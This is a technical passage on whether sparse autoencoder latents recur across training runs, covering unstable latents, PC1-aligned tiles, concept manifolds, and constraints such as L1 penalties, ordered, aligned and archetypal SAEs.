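The table does not isolate the effect of data. Two runs with different seeds would differ in some latents even if both used 500 million activations, so too little data cannot explain all of the 71% of latents that are unshared for Gemma BatchTopK at 50 million. The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show as examples have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely otherwise. A shared start tends to raise the overlap, so runs with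 different seeds might agree less.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from shorter training. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed, but also states that each selected activation was used only once. With batches of 2,048, one pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. If the small runs were that short, their latents may still have been changing when training ended. In the informal GPT-2 experiments, only about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens, although the loss had barely changed.

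SAE features depend on which activations are used for training, as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as far apart as possible. When they chose 5 million activations from Gemma this way, the norms were 29% larger on average than in a random sample. These SAEs reconstructed activations less well, but a language model could describe their latents more accurately in 79% of comparisons.

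More data cannot correct a fault in the objective. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge to the same latents, but only if the best solution is unique and training finds it. That solution need not contain the model's own features. If it absorbs broad features into narrow ones, SAEs trained on more data should do so more. The ReLU SAEs on Gemma fit this expectation, since the 500-million reference had an absorption rate 9.8 percentage points higher than the SAEs trained on 5 million.

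## Subspaces that recur while individual features do not

Most measurements of overlap between SAE runs compare individual latents. Two runs can have few matching latents but still contain groups of latents that span the same subspace.

The same thing happens in PCA when an eigenvalue is degenerate. In the earlier example with variances of 5, 2 and 2, the covariance matrix determines the plane of PC2 and PC3 but not the axes within it. If two analyses return axes in that plane that are rotated 45° from each other, each axis has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to its nearest counterpart, but the two planes are identical. Matching the components one by one would make the analyses look different, although they match in everything that the covariance matrix determines.

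Similarly, a TopK SAE on the Gaussian data of example B reconstructs every point exactly with its four directions $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, however they are rotated together.

### Measuring agreement between subspaces

To compare two groups of latents, we can take an orthonormal basis for the space that each group's decoder directions span. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be these bases, with $p$ and $q$ columns. A natural score is

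$$S = \frac{\|U^\top V\|_F^2}{\min(p,q)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the two subspaces. It is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Large subspaces overlap by chance. Delisle and Tan note that two independent random subspaces have an expected score of $\max(p,q)/d$. In GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, two random 400-dimensional subspaces would score 0.52 on average, so a score of 0.6 for groups of that size would be weak evidence of agreement.

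The dimension of a shared subspace also affects whether rotation within it can make latents look unmatched. In a plane, every direction is within 45° of one of $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, so after any rotation of these four, each still has a match with cosine similarity above the 0.7 threshold. In ten dimensions, after a random rotation of the ten axes and their opposites, a typical direction's best match has a similarity of about 0.6. In a hundred dimensions, it is about 0.27. Rotation can therefore easily explain unmatched latents if they share dozens of dimensions, but not if they share a plane that each run covers well.

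### Ninety-six runs on one layer of GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. Every SAE received the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. For each latent in one run, they measured its reappearance probability, which is the fraction of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. Requiring one-to-one matches gave almost the same set of matched latents.

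The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few latents had a probability near that average. If every latent had the same 75% chance of recurring in each run, the measured fractions would have a standard deviation of 0.044, and nearly all would lie between 0.6 and 0.9. The actual distribution has two peaks. Many latents recurred in almost every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in the middle. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. In their tables for this setting, 45% or 52% of latents are stable and 8% or 10% are unstable.

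Longer training shrank the unstable group at first, but its size levelled off at about 8% of latents after 10 billion tokens. The stable group depends on what GPT-2 has learned, since it collapsed when the procedure was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights.

Unstable latents mostly respond to the surface form of words. Among latents that a language model could describe well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 32% of those of stable ones. In 88 of 100 cases, GPT-5 could tell from the description alone whether a latent was stable.

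To measure how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero in the reconstruction, removing either $N$ stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. By these averages, the factor of four overcompensates, since removing the unstable latents eliminated about 1.6 times as many activations ($4 \times 0.18 = 0.72$, compared with 0.44). Removing the stable latents still reduced the explained variance far more. It also worsened GPT-2's predictions more when the researchers replaced the original activation with the altered reconstruction.

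This is good evidence that a typical unstable latent has little effect. It is weaker evidence about whether a few unstable latents have a large effect, because the researchers drew latents at random.

### The space that unstable latents span

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable latents of different runs occupy the same part of activation space. They first measured how many dimensions each group covers, using the effective rank. If the matrix of decoder directions has singular values $\sigma_i$, and $p_i$ is $\sigma_i$ divided by their sum, the effective rank is

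$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, and singular values of 3 and 1 give 1.75. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was 0.59 to 0.65 of $d$ (about 450 to 500 dimensions) for unstable latents and 0.80 to 0.81 of $d$ (about 620 dimensions) for stable ones. Unstable latents are therefore more concentrated, but they still cover more than half of the space.

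The next test took the main singular directions of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of another run's unstable latents lay in the span of those directions. The amount was close to what the other run's own singular directions captured. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because a random 450-dimensional subspace contains on average 59% of the squared length of any vector in 768 dimensions.

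A classifier provides stronger evidence that unstable latents tend to lie in the same region in every run, although their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict from a latent's decoder direction whether it was unstable, and applied it to a different run. Its F1 score was about 0.7 and hardly changed between runs. If 10% of latents are unstable, labelling every latent as unstable would score only 0.18.

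The researchers tested whether a shared subspace can cause this pattern by building artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the generic features almost perfectly in every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, but the subspaces they spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

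Each of the 20 features has a definite direction, unlike the eigenvectors of a degenerate eigenvalue, which can be any orthogonal axes within their subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of these directions from the SAE's errors. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error to that latent's contribution, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true features better than the latents had. The method requires knowing the correct number of features, so it isn't a practical remedy, but it shows that the directions an SAE learns can vary between runs even when the data contain definite ones.

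Rotation within the plane probably does not fully explain the synthetic result either. If twenty latents were spread evenly around the plane, every direction in it would be within 9° of a latent, so every latent would have a match. The learned latents probably point partly out of the plane or leave much of it uncovered. Gerasimov and colleagues present the synthetic model as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it produces every unstable latent in GPT-2.

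### A well-defined PC1 without a fixed sparse code

A shared subspace can have just one dimension. Delisle and Tan studied ten language models whose massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer along PC1. PCA determines this direction very precisely because the eigenvalue gap is so large. TopK SAEs also reconstruct it almost perfectly, but each run uses a different group of latents.

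They trained TopK SAEs with four latents per dimension and $k=64$ on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They ranked the latents by importance, defined as the increase in next-token loss when a latent is set to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Qwen2.5-7B and three Pythia models gave similar results. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 explains the smallest shares of the variance (70% and 78%), about 90% of the top 50 had a match in another run.

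A latent's stability depended on how closely its decoder direction aligned with PC1, measured by the squared cosine between them. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 were shared at the normal rate for the dictionary. Those above 0.6 recurred in every run, but half of the dictionaries had none. Each model had 38 to 106 latents with alignments between these values, about 1% of its living latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. At most 2.6% of the tiles were shared.

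A small example shows how tiles work. Let PC1 be the direction $v = (1,0,0)$, and suppose an activation is $100v$. One run might have the two unit directions

$$d_+ = (0.5,\ 0.866,\ 0), \qquad d_- = (0.5,\ -0.866,\ 0).$$

1. If both latents have the value 100, their contributions add up to $(100, 0, 0)$. The parts outside PC1 cancel, and the reconstruction is exact.
2. Another run can use $(0.5, 0, 0.866)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.866)$ with the same values and the same result.
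3. Every latent in one run has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to every latent in the other, so none of them is shared.
4. If we set one latent to zero, the parts outside PC1 no longer cancel. The reconstruction becomes $(50, \pm 86.6, 0)$ or $(50, 0, \pm 86.6)$, and three quarters of the squared error is outside PC1.

Tiles rank so high because removing one of them adds a large spurious vector to the activation. This vector grows as the two directions get closer to perpendicular to PC1. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, this left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but caused 97% of the damage.

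A single latent along $v$ would also be exact, but the TopK rule does not favor it because the rule limits only the number of active latents, not their values. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with PC1. The number of tiles in GPT-2 rose from 35 at $k=32$ to 65 at $k=64$, but only to about 70 at $k=128$. Doubling the dictionary size left the number of tiles almost unchanged.

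The subspaces that these groups span agree only partly across runs. For a broader set of 141 PC1-aligned latents in Qwen2.5-7B, the average squared cosine between subspaces from different runs was 0.36, against 0.04 expected by chance. Sharing a single direction would raise the chance value by less than 0.01, so the subspaces share more than PC1, but most of their directions differ. For the corresponding 455 latents in GPT-2, the average was 0.68, only slightly above the chance value of 0.59.

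The variance in PC1 also makes reconstruction scores look better than they should. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside PC1}} .$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, about 0.11% of the total variance lies outside PC1 ($1-w_1 \approx 0.0011$). The SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. SAEs still explained clearly more of this variance than PCA did. In GPT-2, 64 active latents left 14% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the 64 principal components after PC1 and 36% when PCA could choose the best 64 components for each token.

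### Fixing the code for PC1

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in the example in favor of a latent aligned with PC1, which has a total value of 100, compared with 200 for the two-latent code. By the triangle inequality, the values of unit-length latents that reconstruct $x$ exactly must sum to at least $\|x\|$, with equality only if every active latent points along $x$.

Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the loss of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. As they increased the penalty, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. SAEs that used a ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of TopK shared at least 95% of their top 50 latents across runs in all eight models tested. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly classed under 1% of latents in such SAEs as unstable, although these SAEs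 explained less variance than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents.

With the L1 penalty, the number of latents with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and the proportion of them that were shared rose from 3% to 72%. Such latents still made up 73% of the top 50, so the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one aligned latent. The argument from a single isolated direction therefore explains why the penalty breaks ties, but not which dictionary training then finds. Real activations also vary outside PC1, and the code with the lowest penalty for the whole activation need not contain a latent along PC1. The strength of the penalty also matters. In another set of GPT-2 runs, which also clipped the gradients, the same coefficient left almost every latent inactive.

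A more direct remedy is to remove PC1 from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where the top 50 had been less stable than the dictionary as a whole, this raised their sharing rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The SAEs also reconstructed the variance outside PC1 better, by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models. Starting one latent along PC1 and letting it train freely also raised the sharing rate of the top 50 in GPT-2, from 5.5% to 68%, but it made the reconstruction worse.

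Removing PC1 does not make the dictionary as a whole much more stable. Without PC1, 44% to 68% of all living latents were shared between runs, compared with 47% to 66% for ordinary SAEs. PC1 explains why the most important latents differ between runs, but most unmatched latents have little to do with PC1.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

The remaining disagreement may also arise because some concepts do not correspond to single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that models often represent continuous concepts along curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature or a date, and applied PCA to the activations at the last token. The days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface. Moving an activation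 along one of these shapes smoothly changed the probabilities of related words, so the shapes affect what the model predicts.

An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the subspace that contains the whole shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. Alternatively, each latent can respond to one region, so that the latents cover the shape like tiles. (These are different from the tiles that rebuild PC1, which are active together on the same tokens.)

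The four directions $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$ can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius one in a plane exactly, however they are rotated, as in example B. Seven latents spaced evenly around the circle can cover it with one active at a time, with a squared error of at most $\sin^2(25.7^\circ) = 0.19$. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all seven latents together leaves the average error unchanged, so different runs can place them differently. If the data instead form seven tight clusters, one for each day of the week, the best position for each latent is on a cluster, and rotating the latents off the clusters increases the error.

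Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains much of the instability of SAE latents, because many sets of latents can represent the same shape equally well. But a circle alone would not produce unmatched latents. After any rotation, each of the seven latents is still within 25.7° of an original latent, so its best cosine similarity is at least 0.90. Two runs that differed by such a rotation would pass a matching test, although their latents would respond to different parts of the circle. For the similarity to fall below 0.7, the shape must occupy more dimensions, the latents must cover it more coarsely, or they must also represent something else.

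In practice, SAEs seem to do something between capture and covering separate regions. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and selected latents one at a time to reconstruct each shape as well as possible. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of latents enough to span the shape. They call this dilution, meaning that many overlapping latents each cover part of the shape and no small group covers all of it. For calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

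The paper also compares the SAEs with one another. Their decoder directions were only weakly similar, but their codes agreed closely on activations from the same manifold. This supports the idea that SAEs can share a geometry without sharing latents. But the SAEs differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. The paper also acknowledges that part of the agreement follows from good reconstruction, since any code that reproduces the activations accurately must preserve their geometry in some form.

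Comparing subspaces also requires a rule for deciding which latents belong together. For colours, days and temperatures, the similarity between decoder directions did not show which latents represented the same concept, but statistics on which latents are active together worked better. Latents that jointly span a shape tend to be active on the same tokens, while those that cover separate regions of it tend not to be active together. Bhalla and colleagues used these patterns to find groups without labels, but they call the method unreliable because many latents respond to several concepts.

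### Why the most important latents can be the least stable

The GPT-2 results seem to conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents account for most of the reconstruction and most of its effect on predictions, but Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents are the least stable.

Much of the difference comes from which latents each study examined. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from large groups, while Delisle and Tan looked at the very top of a ranking. The next table shows how the percentage of shared latents in Delisle and Tan's SAEs changes as the cutoff moves down the ranking.

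| Model | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | All living latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.0 | 6.0 | 52.8 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 62.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100.0 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 58.1 |

In GPT-2, the top 300 latents are more stable than the dictionary as a whole, even though they include the unstable top 50. Based on the table, about 71% of the latents ranked 51 to 300 are shared. Across all latents, importance and stability have a weak positive rank correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. The tiles reverse this relationship only among the top-ranked latents, and they are too few to affect the overall correlation much.

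Random sampling also makes the tiles harder to notice. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs had about 2,960 living latents. Roughly 1,580 of these had no match in a given other run, and only about 65 of the unmatched latents were tiles, so a random sample of unmatched latents would contain about 4% tiles. A sample of 400 would still include about 16 tiles, and removing them might cause visible damage, since removing a single top-50 latent raised GPT-2's loss by about 0.1 on average.

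The massive activations were therefore probably less prominent in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Their SAEs explained 89% of the variance, whereas Delisle and Tan's explained 99.6% in total and 86% outside PC1. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance in both studies, the 11% that Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs left unexplained would be more than three times all the variance outside PC1. Neither study tests this explanation, and the SAEs also differed in size and training data.

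The ranking also depends heavily on the first token of each text, where massive activations usually occur. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the loss they used for ranking, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. So for the rest of the text, more important latents also tend to be more stable, as Gerasimov and colleagues found.

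Setting latents to zero also exaggerates the importance of tiles, because it breaks the cancellation completely. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with another positive value from the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared. The share in Pythia-1.4B was only 27.5%, so the choice of replacement value does not fully explain the effect in that model.

The tiles ranked highly but were not useful for changing a specific behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents. Editing five from the ordinary top 50 never worked, while editing five from a ranking that excluded PC1-aligned latents worked on 32% of the test sentences.

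## Constraints that make sparse dictionaries more reproducible

Adding an L1 penalty or removing PC1 before training makes some latents recur across runs, whereas a plain TopK SAE places them differently each time. These constraints, like several others that researchers have proposed, select among dictionaries that reconstruction error alone does not distinguish. A constraint can make runs agree by steering them all towards structure in the activations, or by making them alike whatever the activations contain. Greater agreement is therefore a reason to trust the dictionary only if there is some reason to think the constraint describes the model.

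### Signed latents, less overlap and a stronger encoder

Nelson and colleagues use the dictionary with two pairs of directions in one plane in an impossibility theorem. For every continuous encoder on that dictionary, another encoder meets the same error bound but activates different latents on some inputs. For example, if the pairs are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.894, 0.447)$, $(0.447, 0.894)$, the point $(1,1)$ has the code $(1,1)$ in the first pair and $(0.745, 0.745)$ in the second. The codes could therefore differ between runs even if every run returned this dictionary. The example is extreme because all of its directions lie in a subspace of only $k$ dimensions, so the theorem shows that ambiguous codes are possible without showing that they are common.

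Restricted isometry would rule out the ambiguity, but nobody can check it for every set of latents. Nelson and colleagues define an approximate restricted isometry property, which requires it only for sets that occur in the data, each combining the latents active on one input with those active on another. They state in their second theorem that if two SAEs both satisfy this property and reconstruct well enough, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, and the differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

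"Well enough" is a severe condition. For activations of length one and $k=40$, the theorem's formula permits an error of at most 0.7% of the activation's length, even if latents that are active together are perfectly perpendicular. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 41%. The theorem also requires that, for every latent, some two inputs share that latent and no other. A "labrador" latent cannot meet this requirement if "dog" is active whenever it is, whereas a dictionary that absorbs "dog" into "labrador" can. (After the paper's acceptance, the researchers found while formalising the proof in the Lean proof language that one of their assumptions was too weak, and replaced it.)

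They made three changes to the TopK SAE, each added to the previous ones:

1. The SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents in absolute value, so a latent can be negative. One latent can then do the work of two with opposite directions.
2. A penalty discourages overlap within the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents that respond most strongly to an input. Up to a constant factor, it is
$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\neq j \in S} (d_i^\top d_j)^2 ,$$
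where the $d_i$ are unit decoder directions.
3. The encoder works in five steps instead of one. Each step takes the previous code as an input, so the encoder can correct for interference between the latents it has already selected.

iSAE uses the first two changes, and iSAE-ME uses all three. On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.94 with signed latents and above 0.99 with all three changes. But the synthetic features had both positive and negative values, so signed latents matched how the data was generated.

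The results on real activations were mixed. The next table covers SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k=40$ on Pythia-160M and on DINOv2, an image model. After matching latents between two runs, the overlap column gives the number active in both on the same input, divided by the number active in either. The last column is the distance between the two codes relative to their average length.

| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active latents | Code difference |
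|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-160M | Signed latents | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.442 |
| DINOv2 | Signed latents | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.424 |
| DINOv2 | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.372 |
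| DINOv2 | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.451 |

Two TopK runs on Pythia had an overlap of 0.398, meaning they shared about 23 of their 40 active latents. Signed latents raised this to about 31. Adding the penalty lowered it again, although the penalty did reduce the overlap between directions. The sum in the penalty was 0.183 for TopK and 0.114 for iSAE, the latter close to the 0.103 expected for 80 random directions. The penalty did make the codes on Pythia more stable when a slower search algorithm replaced the SAE's encoder, so the encoder seems to have prevented the improvement. The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable dictionary. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, which is consistent with a more flexible encoder having more local optima.

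Signed latents did worse in a test that removes an unwanted association from a classifier by setting latents to zero. TopK scored 0.381, iSAE 0.348 and iSAE-ME 0.293. The test may favour TopK, since zero is the natural "off" value of a latent that is never negative.

### Latents in a fixed order

PCA suggests a different rule, which is to also count the reconstruction error when only the first few directions are available. In the first example, where the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 8 and 2, any two perpendicular directions reconstruct the data exactly. With only the first direction, the error is 10 minus the variance along that direction, so it is 5 for the horizontal axis and 2 for PC1. Counting this error therefore favors PC1. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams proved in 2014 that averaging the error over every prefix (the first direction, the first two, and so on) makes a linear autoencoder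 with perpendicular directions return the principal components in order.

Wang and colleagues apply this to SAEs. Their ordered SAE selects its active latents as usual, then has to reconstruct the activation from the first latent, the first two, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \big\|x - D_{1:\ell}\, z_{1:\ell}\big\|^2 ,$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the weight on the prefix of length $\ell$. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use only a few prefix lengths and so leave the order within each group open.

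The paper states that if the data have an exact, non-negative sparse code and the true dictionary meets the spark condition, the best solution is the true dictionary, sorted by how often each feature is active. A small example contradicts this. Suppose two features of length one are 40° apart, each is active alone on half of the tokens, and only one latent can be active per token. With the true dictionary, the first latent alone leaves half of the tokens unexplained, for an error of 0.5, and both latents together leave no error, so the average is 0.25 if the two prefixes have equal weight. A single latent halfway between the features is 20° from each and has a lower error of $\sin^2 20^\circ = 0.117$ for both prefixes, so the prefix rule favours feature hedging.

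The rule still helped in the synthetic test with 100 directions in 80 dimensions. Using it as the loss, together with a training schedule that froze latents one after another, raised recovery from 0.479 to 0.814. Agreement between runs rose much less, from 0.572 to 0.664. The ordinary TopK runs resembled one another more than they resembled the true dictionary, so they partly agreed on wrong directions.

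On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents put matched latents in similar positions across seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Their early latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but their late latents were less stable, and average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses. Covering every prefix of the dictionary takes more computation. Ordered SAEs probably suit a researcher who needs a short, repeatable list of features better than one who needs wide coverage.

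### Tying the encoder to the decoder

An SAE's encoder and decoder are usually free to point in unrelated directions. Suppose an activation is $a\,d$, where $d$ is one latent's decoder direction, and let $e$ be that latent's encoder vector. Without a bias, the latent takes the value $a\,(e^\top d)$, which equals the correct value $a$ only if $e^\top d = 1$. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, measured this product in several public SAEs and found that latents fell into two groups, one with products near zero. Latents with higher products tended to have closer counterparts in a larger SAE (correlation 0.65) and were somewhat easier for a language model to explain (correlation 0.32).

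Aligned training fixes the product at 1. It trains a free vector $r$ for each latent and computes the encoder vector as

$$e = r + \frac{1 - r^\top d}{\|d\|^2}\, d .$$

On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, this constraint made the decoder directions of two TopK runs more similar throughout training. It also reduced dead latents from about 20% to almost none in ReLU SAEs with 4,000 latents, and usually improved reconstruction. A stricter constraint, using the same vector for encoding and decoding, made reconstruction worse. The main drawback the paper reports is that standard SAEs on Gemma were marginally better at removing unwanted associations when few latents were active.

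There is a reason for the rule apart from agreement between runs, but the rule does not select among tied solutions. In example B, an SAE can use $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$ for both encoding and decoding, and the encoder-decoder product is 1 at every rotation. In the earlier example, a latent's encoder vector was $(1,-0.75)$ in one run and $(1, 0.75)$ in another, and its product with the decoder direction $(1,0)$ is also 1 both times. Aligned training must therefore work by keeping runs away from poor solutions. Part of the gain may come simply from including fewer dead latents in the average.

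### Directions inside the convex hull of the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where decoder directions can lie. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them with non-negative weights that sum to one. An archetypal SAE builds each decoder direction as such an average of real activations, or in practice of cluster centres that summarise them:

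$$D = WC + \Lambda ,$$

where the rows of $C$ are the fixed centres, the rows of $W$ hold the weights, and each row of $D$ is a decoder direction. The small correction $\Lambda$ lets directions leave the hull by a limited distance. The intention is to exclude directions unrelated to the data. On DINOv2, the average similarity between runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs, at almost the same reconstruction quality.

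For centred data, the rule normally restricts the lengths of vectors but not their directions. The hull contains the origin and normally a small region around it, so a short enough vector in any direction lies inside. In example A, the hull is the triangle with corners $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$. The wrong direction $-g_1$ is allowed at half length, because $-g_1/2$ is the midpoint between $g_2$ and $g_3$. The true directions and their opposites therefore remain tied when two latents can be active. If the data are far from the origin, all the allowed directions lie in a narrow cone, which is enough to make their cosine similarities high.

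Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, offer a simpler explanation for the agreement. The standard implementation starts with $W$ as the identity matrix, so every run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, and the similarity between runs is 1 before training starts. They tested this on Pythia-160M activations and on DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, centring the data in both cases.

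| SAE | Similarity, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia | Similarity, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.80 | 93.7% | 0.57 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.83 | 75.8% | 0.76 | 54.2% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.89 | 91.4% | 0.93 | 57.0% |

An ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the shared centres is more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructs better. In a separate experiment on Pythia, each archetypal run had its own random weights. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance to the nearest direction in the other run fell from 0.88 to 0.35, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17. The hull constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

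These experiments are small and use one set of training parameters, but they undermine the claim that the hull makes runs converge. They do not show that archetypal SAEs are useless. Brzozowski and Chung propose distinguishing stability, or agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, or convergence from different starting points. Plotting the distance between runs over time separates the two, because it shows whether runs that agree at the end were ever different.

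### Reproducibility by stipulation

The limiting case is to fix the random seed. If the data order and the software are also fixed, every run returns the same SAE. A researcher could also draw 32,768 random directions once, freeze them as the decoder of every SAE, and train only the encoders. The dictionaries would then match with a similarity of exactly 1, even if the language model had random weights. (How well such SAEs perform is a separate question.)

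Bayes' rule shows why this agreement carries no information. Let $T$ be the claim that the directions are true features and $A$ the observation that the runs agree. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(\text{not } T \mid A)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \text{not } T)} .$$

With a frozen decoder, agreement is certain whether or not $T$ is true, so the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. Agreement is evidence for $T$ only to the extent that it is less likely when the directions are not features.

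Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M, with one SAE in each pair trained on the Pile and the other on Dolma. When both started from the same seed, the order of their latents matched almost perfectly and their average similarity was 0.8. They suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting positions, so this agreement may not show that the features are independent of the corpus.

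Agreeing to use the same published SAE is still useful because it lets researchers share labels and check one another's experiments, whether or not its latents would reappear in training with a different seed.

PCA also owes its uniqueness to added rules. Reconstruction error alone determines the subspace of the first $k$ components, provided there is an eigenvalue gap after the $k$th, but any basis of that subspace reconstructs equally well. Requiring perpendicular axes and ordering them by variance leaves only one. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features with variance 5 each, along $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. Their covariance matrix is

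$$\frac{5}{10}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{5}{10}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the matrix from the first example again. Every large sample gives PC1 along $(1,1)$, about 27° from either feature, and PC2 along $(1,-1)$, about 63° from either (ignoring sign).

Unlike a frozen random dictionary, PCA components depend on the activations and would change if the covariance did. Their recurrence in new documents is therefore evidence about the covariance matrix, but not evidence for perpendicular axes, because PCA returns perpendicular axes from any data.

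Every decomposition needs some rule, and some rules are better founded than others, but the support for a rule has to come from something other than the agreement it produces between seeds. Sparsity has some such support. Most subjects are absent from most texts, so a model that represents many specific subjects should have most of those features at zero on any given token. That argument does not establish how many latents should be active, and it does not justify absorbing a "starts with S" feature into a latent for "short".

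Reconstruction error can also indicate whether a constraint suits the data. Allowing signed latents lowered the squared error by 29% on Nelson and colleagues' synthetic data, where the features had signs, but raised it by 7% on Pythia and 8% on DINOv2. This is evidence against signed features in those models, but only mild evidence, because the researchers note that earlier work with signed latents found the opposite, perhaps because of differences in training.

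Comparing dictionaries with known variables would give stronger support. Fel and colleagues compared them with the weight vectors that image classifiers use to recognise each class, which are directions the model certainly uses. On ResNet50, the best match for each class had an average alignment of 0.62 in the largest relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.31 in a TopK SAE of the same size. They also made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20 and tested whether single latents could detect each object. Latents from archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time and those from TopK SAEs about 82%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the set.

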